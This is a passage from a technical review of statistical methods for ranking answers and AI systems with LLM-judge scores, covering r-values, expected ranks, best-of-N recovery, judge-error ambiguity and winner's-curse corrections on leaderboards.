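That value is too low because the proof accounts for how noise changes the threshold but not for how it increases the spread of the scores. With a noise variance of 0.38, 13.7% of the scores exceed the threshold of 1.28, compared with 10% without noise. In this example, noise reduces the share of selected candidates only when its variance is above about 2.1. A suitable constant can therefore exist, but it is larger than the one in the appendix. None of this affects coverage, which depends only on the conformal calibration.

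### What the TruthfulQA ratings show

Zeng and colleagues used an LLM judge in only one experiment, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. They generated answers with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and, for each question, selected the one most similar to the reference answers. GPT-4o then rated how well that answer addressed the original question and several rewordings of it, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place.

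Many answers had the same score, and the experiment was meant to show that r-values can separate them. These are the ten best answers by r-value:

| Rank by r-value | r-value | Score | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03357 | 10.0 | 0.712 |
| 2 | 0.03542 | 10.0 | 0.557 |
| 3 | 0.03590 | 10.0 | 0.530 |
| 4 | 0.03680 | 10.0 | 1.340 |
| 5 | 0.03691 | 9.9 | 0.902 |
| 6 | 0.03698 | 9.9 | 0.840 |
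| 7 | 0.03729 | 9.9 | 0.768 |
| 8 | 0.03811 | 9.9 | 0.673 |
| 9 | 0.03830 | 9.9 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.03933 | 9.9 | 1.255 |

Although the paper recommends top-k shares for judge ratings, these r-values appear to come from the normal formula. The experiment's description mentions computing a mean and a variance for each answer and applying the empirical Bayes method, but not counting top-k places.

The table mostly contradicts the paper's claim that smaller r-values indicate more stable answers. Among the answers with a score of 9.9, the r-value falls as the standard error rises from 0.657 to 0.902, and only the answer with an error of 1.255 ranks lower. The answers with a score of 10.0 follow the same pattern. The normal formula should produce this pattern, because its threshold first falls and then rises as the noise variance increases.

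The reward for moderate noise makes sense on an unbounded scale, where an answer with a noisy score may be much better than its score suggests. It doesn't make sense at the top of a bounded scale, because an answer that scores 9.9 out of 10 can be at most 0.1 points better than its score but several points worse.

The r-values also cluster between 0.034 and 0.039, with none below, although they should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is likely because the normal prior assigns the very top ranks to latent scores above 10, which no answer can have.

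The scores and standard errors in the table are also incompatible if the score is the mean of the ratings. A mean of exactly 10 requires every rating to be 10, so the standard error would be 0. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, because a mean of at least 9.95 allows a standard error of at most 0.05. Perhaps the score column contains the rating for the original question alone, or the error column contains a different measure of spread. But 1.340 is too large even for a standard deviation, which cannot exceed 0.71 for a bounded score with a mean of 9.95.

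The tied ranks in the original table imply that 11 answers scored 10.0 and 19 scored 9.9. Seven answers with a perfect score are therefore missing from the top ten, which includes six answers with lower scores. The standard errors of those seven are not reported, so their scores might be very unstable, but the formula could also have ranked them lower for being too consistent.

Some of the variation in the ratings may come from the judge's instruction to "avoid assigning the same score to every question", which could make a stable answer look unstable. The judge also rates all the rewordings in one reply, so the ratings aren't independent.

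The table shows that r-values can turn tied scores into a complete order, but breaking the ties at random would also do this. The experiment doesn't compare the new order with human ratings or any other independent measure of quality, so it provides no evidence that the new order is better. It also doesn't test the top-k method on judge ratings. A more informative test would collect the ratings in separate calls, compute both kinds of r-value and check which one ranks the answers people prefer higher.

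## Which estimators rank answers and systems best, and what does that cost in calibration?

R-values suit a developer who wants to keep the best few answers, but accurate values or a full ordering call for different estimates from the same posterior. A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible mistake, and the best estimate has the lowest expected penalty.

| Goal | Cost of a mistake | Best estimate |
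|---|---|---|
| Accurate values | squared error in the latent score | posterior mean |
| Full ordering | squared error in the rank | posterior expected rank |
| Choosing a top fraction | number of answers wrongly kept or dropped | probability of being in the top fraction |

The expected rank of answer i is 1 plus the expected number of better answers:

1 + Σ P(θⱼ > θᵢ, given the data), summed over all other answers j

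Sorting the answers by this number gives the final ordering. In the Normal-Normal model, an answer is expected to beat a fraction Φ((m − μ) / √(τ² + v)) of a large group, where m and v are the answer's posterior mean and variance and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

With μ = 0 and τ² = 1, each of these three answers comes first on one criterion:

| | Answer E | Answer F | Answer G |
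|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Noise variance | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Posterior mean | 0.91 | **1.00** | 0.92 |
| Expected share of answers it beats | **81%** | 79% | 75% |
| Probability of being in the top 5% | 0.01 | 0.18 | **0.21** |

E is almost certainly good but not exceptional. F and G could be below average, which would lower their rank by many places, but G has the best chance of being outstanding. If the aim is to maximize the total quality of the selected answers rather than the number of correct picks, the posterior mean is again the right criterion.

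The choice may matter less in practice than this example suggests. In *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, Lin, Louis and colleagues (2003) compared several ways of ranking under a normal prior and normal noise. Ranks that minimize squared error performed very well under a broad range of loss functions, including ones that count items ranked on the wrong side of a cut-off. They didn't test bounded or discrete scores.

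Expected ranks also show how well the data can distinguish the items being ranked. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* gives the example of ten Dutch hospitals treating stroke patients. Their expected ranks ran from 1.7 to 8.6 instead of 1 to 10, and six were close to the middle rank of 5.5.

### Why posterior means are too close together

Posterior means are the most accurate estimates of individual latent scores, but as a group they vary less than the latent scores do:

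τ² = variance of the posterior means + average posterior variance

A histogram of posterior means therefore understates how much the answers differ, while a histogram of raw scores overstates it. The table shows the size of both errors when τ² and σ² are both 1. With these values, 10% of the latent scores exceed 1.28.

| Estimate | Variance | Share above 1.28 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
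| Raw score | 2 | 18% | 1.00 |
| Posterior mean | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.50 |
| Stretched posterior mean | 1 | 10% | 0.59 |

The last row shows constrained Bayes estimates, which multiply each posterior mean's distance from the average by 1.41 to restore the correct variance.

Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, point out that no single set of estimates can be optimal for individual values, ranks and the histogram at once. Their compromise averages all the posteriors into one estimated distribution of latent scores, takes evenly spaced quantiles of that distribution, one per answer, and assigns them in order of expected rank. With ten answers and an estimated distribution of N(0, 1), the top-ranked answer gets the 95% quantile, 1.64, and the next gets the 85% quantile, 1.04. In mathematical analysis and simulations, this method did better overall than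 posterior means and constrained Bayes estimates. Lockwood's R function *triple_goal* returns all three kinds of estimate and the expected ranks.

Stretching the estimates improves the histogram but worsens calibration. In the example with equal variances, answers with a stretched estimate of 1.64 have an average latent score of only 1.16. A user who reports stretched estimates should still take each answer's 95% range from its posterior, not center a range on the stretched value.

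### When a transformation changes the order

Converting probabilities to log-odds never changes the order of single scores, but it can change the order of averages. Suppose a judge scores two answers under two wordings of the prompt:

| | Scores | Mean probability | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.745 | 2.30 |
| Second answer | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The second answer ranks higher by mean probability, but the first ranks higher by mean log-odds. If the score is a well-calibrated probability that the answer is correct, the mean probability is the natural choice because it estimates how often such answers will be correct.

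The order of posterior means can also depend on the scale. If one answer's log-odds have a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the first is ahead in log-odds. In mean probability it is behind, 0.78 to 0.82. Expected ranks and top-fraction probabilities avoid this problem because they use only the order of the latent scores. The first answer has a 60% chance of being the better one on either scale. (Fitting the model itself on a different scale can still change the posterior, and with it the ranks.)

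### Mean or mode?

When a judge returns token probabilities, an answer can also be scored by either the most probable rating or the probability-weighted mean. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two with four judges, three prompt formats and five test sets, with and without written reasoning. Using the mean identified the human-preferred answer more often in 92 of the 120 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they share judges and test items, but the advantage was often large.

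The table shows results for judges that rated each answer separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning. The test set is RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers. A tie counts as half correct. The squared error measures how far a method's degree of preference was from the human verdict.

| Method | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o squared error | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
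| Mode | 84.0% | 0.118 | 72.2% | 0.192 |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 0.109 | 75.0% | 0.186 |
| Mean | 88.0% | 0.102 | 79.3% | 0.155 |
| Mean minus downside risk | 88.4% | 0.100 | 79.9% | 0.152 |
| Probability of the higher rating | 87.8% | 0.096 | 78.9% | 0.161 |

Nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from breaking ties. With GPT-4o, the mode tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean chose correctly on 72% of those. Ties earn half credit, so breaking them added 3.7 points of the total 4.0-point gain. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

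The method that ranked answers best sometimes had less well-calibrated preferences than another method. GPT-4o was most accurate with a method that subtracts "downside risk", a measure of how far the distribution extends below its mean. The lowest squared error came from a different method, which compares how likely a rating drawn for one answer is to be above or below a rating drawn for the other.

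*TrustJudge* tested whether a judge's ratings of individual answers agree with its direct comparisons between them. With Llama 3.1 70B, the two conflicted for 23.3% of pairs when the judge wrote whole numbers from 1 to 5. The conflict rate fell to 14.9% with probability-weighted means on a finer scale, though agreement between two outputs of one judge isn't evidence that either is right. The mean also loses some information, because an answer certain to score 4 has the same mean as one equally likely to score 3 or 5.

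### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection needs a judge that can order answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each, using GPT-5 as the judge on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the data, and Landesberg describes them as proxies for true quality.

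The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

Recovery was only 21.0%, although the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts got good answers from every model, and the judge gave those answers higher scores, but that doesn't help to choose among four answers to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average reduced the correlation to 0.27.

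A Gaussian model turns this within-prompt correlation into a prediction. Suppose that true quality O follows N(0, 1) and the judge's score is

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²) Z, with Z ~ N(0, 1)

S then has variance 1 and correlation ρ with O, and an answer with score S has expected quality ρS. The highest of four scores averages 1.03, so the selected answer has an average quality of 1.03ρ. Perfect selection would give 1.03, since O has the same distribution as S. Recovery therefore equals ρ for any number of answers.

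The formula predicts 27%, six points more than the judge achieved. Part of the gap comes from ties, since the judge used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs. But the number of scores can't explain the whole gap. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. The real judge probably used a few of its 20 scores much more often than the rest. Landesberg also lists non-normal tails and noise that varies with quality as possible causes, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

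The formula did fairly well for other judges, which Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five predictions are within six points of the actual recovery. A Gaussian model can therefore usefully predict how well selection by the scores will work, even though it is plainly wrong for single scores on a coarse scale.

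Asking the judge to compare answers directly can recover some of the information lost to ties. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Separate scoring did better in small tests that had four answers per prompt and compared all six pairs. GPT-4.1 mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8% on 40 prompts.

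Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. With five scores per answer, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two answers when their scores were close gave 51.0% correct choices, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Better calibration did not improve selection. Isotonic regression raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges but changed recovery by −0.3 points, which is expected because it never reverses the order of two scores. Badly calibrated ranges can still be useful for ordering prompts. When Landesberg asked the judge to state 95% ranges for its scores, the ranges contained the reference score only 74% of the time, but the judge's choice tended to lose the most on prompts with wide ranges. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges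 for a reference check captured 26% of the possible improvement over checking random prompts, compared with 5% for sending the quarter with the smallest lead between the top two scores.

### Does the noise distribution affect the ranking?

Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, found that the choice of distribution had almost no effect on the final order. Their judge compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles in every possible pair and in both orders, which makes 240 comparisons per article. Each comparison gives a probability p that summary i is better than summary j, and a statistical model combines these into one latent score per summary. In the soft Bradley–Terry model, for example, a comparison contributes the factor

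Λ(sᵢ − sⱼ)^p · (1 − Λ(sᵢ − sⱼ))^(1 − p)

where Λ is the logistic function. The linear-Gaussian alternative treats the score difference itself as normally distributed. A third model passes the difference through Λ but assumes normal noise around the result.

Fathullah and Gales also measured the uncertainty of each article's ranking by the spread of the posterior over its latent scores. The last column of the table gives the probability that an above-average ranking has lower measured uncertainty than a below-average one, where guessing would give 50%. The judge was Flan-T5, a small older model.

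| Model of the comparisons | Rank correlation with human ratings | Good ranking gets the lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-Gaussian | 0.423 | 54.6% |
| Logistic with normal noise | 0.423 | 64.9% |
| Logistic with beta distribution (soft Bradley–Terry) | 0.423 | 64.1% |

The linear-Gaussian model ranked the summaries as well as the others did, but its uncertainty estimates barely distinguished its good rankings from its bad ones. This is probably because, with a fixed noise variance, its posterior spread depends only on which comparisons the judge made and not on their results, so the spread was the same for every article, as each had the same 240 comparisons. With a logistic curve, the spread also depends on how far apart the summaries are.

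Good uncertainty estimates become valuable when the judge can't make every comparison. The program can then choose the pair whose order is most likely to be wrong, which for summaries with posterior means μᵢ > μⱼ has the probability

P(sᵢ < sⱼ) = Φ((μⱼ − μᵢ) / √(variance of sᵢ − sⱼ))

For ratings of coherence, this rule needed about 28 comparisons per article to reach 90% of the rank correlation achieved with all 240. An earlier rule, which tries to reduce the total uncertainty of the scores, needed 83. Two different noise distributions gave almost the same results with the new rule, so the choice of rule mattered more than the exact shape of the noise.

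### Rankings that more scores cannot settle

All these methods assume that an answer with a higher latent judge score is better. If the judge makes systematic errors, its scores may not determine which of two systems is better, however many answers it grades. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies when judge scores alone are enough to determine the true order.

With pass/fail verdicts, they are enough under fairly mild conditions. If the judge has the same error rates for every system and passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, a system with more correct answers also gets more passes. The order is therefore right even though the pass rates are wrong. With three or more ratings, this argument fails. Suppose a judge gives two systems these ratings:

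| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, judge's ratings | 12% | 60% | 28% | 2.16 |
| System B, judge's ratings | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.10 |
| System A, true ratings if the judge inflates some 2s | 12% | 80% | 8% | 1.96 |
| System B, true ratings if the judge inflates some 2s | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.00 |

A is better if the judge makes no errors, but B is better if the judge gives a 3 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 and rates the rest correctly. Both explanations fit the judge's ratings exactly, so we need human labels or prior knowledge about the judge to tell which is right. This ambiguity mainly affects close comparisons, because a system with far more 3s and far fewer 1s than another will usually be ahead under any plausible pattern of errors.

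Vossler and colleagues put a prior on the judge's error rates, so uncertainty about the judge widens the ranges for the systems' ranks. They also drop ratings that a model gave to models in its own family. The table compares their method with a bootstrap that treats the judges' scores as correct. Coverage is the share of 95% ranges that contain the true rank.

| Data | Bootstrap correlation | Bootstrap coverage | Bayesian correlation | Bayesian coverage |
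|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions, right or wrong) | 0.720 | 72.2% | 0.818 | 85.2% |
| TLDR (summaries, multi-point ratings) | 0.885 | 72.9% | 0.885 | 91.7% |
| Omni-MATH (proofs and problems, three ratings) | 0.758 | 54.4% | 0.773 | 56.1% |

On Omni-MATH, even the Bayesian ranges missed the true rank almost half the time. Allowing the judge's behavior to differ from system to system raised coverage to 71.9%, and allowing larger differences raised it to about 90%. The first change also made the ordering slightly worse, lowering the rank correlation from 0.773 to 0.749. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the published version, concludes that rankings based only on LLM judges are robust on many data sets but not all.

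### The winner's score is too high

A leaderboard can also rank the right system first and still overstate its performance, because the top system's average score tends to be too high whatever the noise distribution (the winner's curse).

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias with a bootstrap that draws fewer tasks than the test contains. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it works as follows:

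1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks with replacement and find the system with the highest score on them.
2. Subtract that system's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a larger test has less noise.

The smaller draws are necessary because an ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when several systems are nearly tied. The estimated bias was 0.9 percentage points, and correcting for it lowers the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in this leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The ranking is also uncertain, since the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place system in 26.4%.

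Across 14 leaderboards, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. LLM judges score two of the benchmarks, and both had small corrections: 0.54 points on AlpacaEval 2 (805 tasks) and 0.09 points on WildBench (988 tasks).

To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and measured its score again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation with known true scores, it reduced the bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error of a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 because the correction doesn't remove the chance error in a particular test.

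The correction can overshoot when the real differences between systems are about as large as the noise. It also treats the judge's scores as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between repeated runs of the judge or any bias the judge has toward the winner's style.
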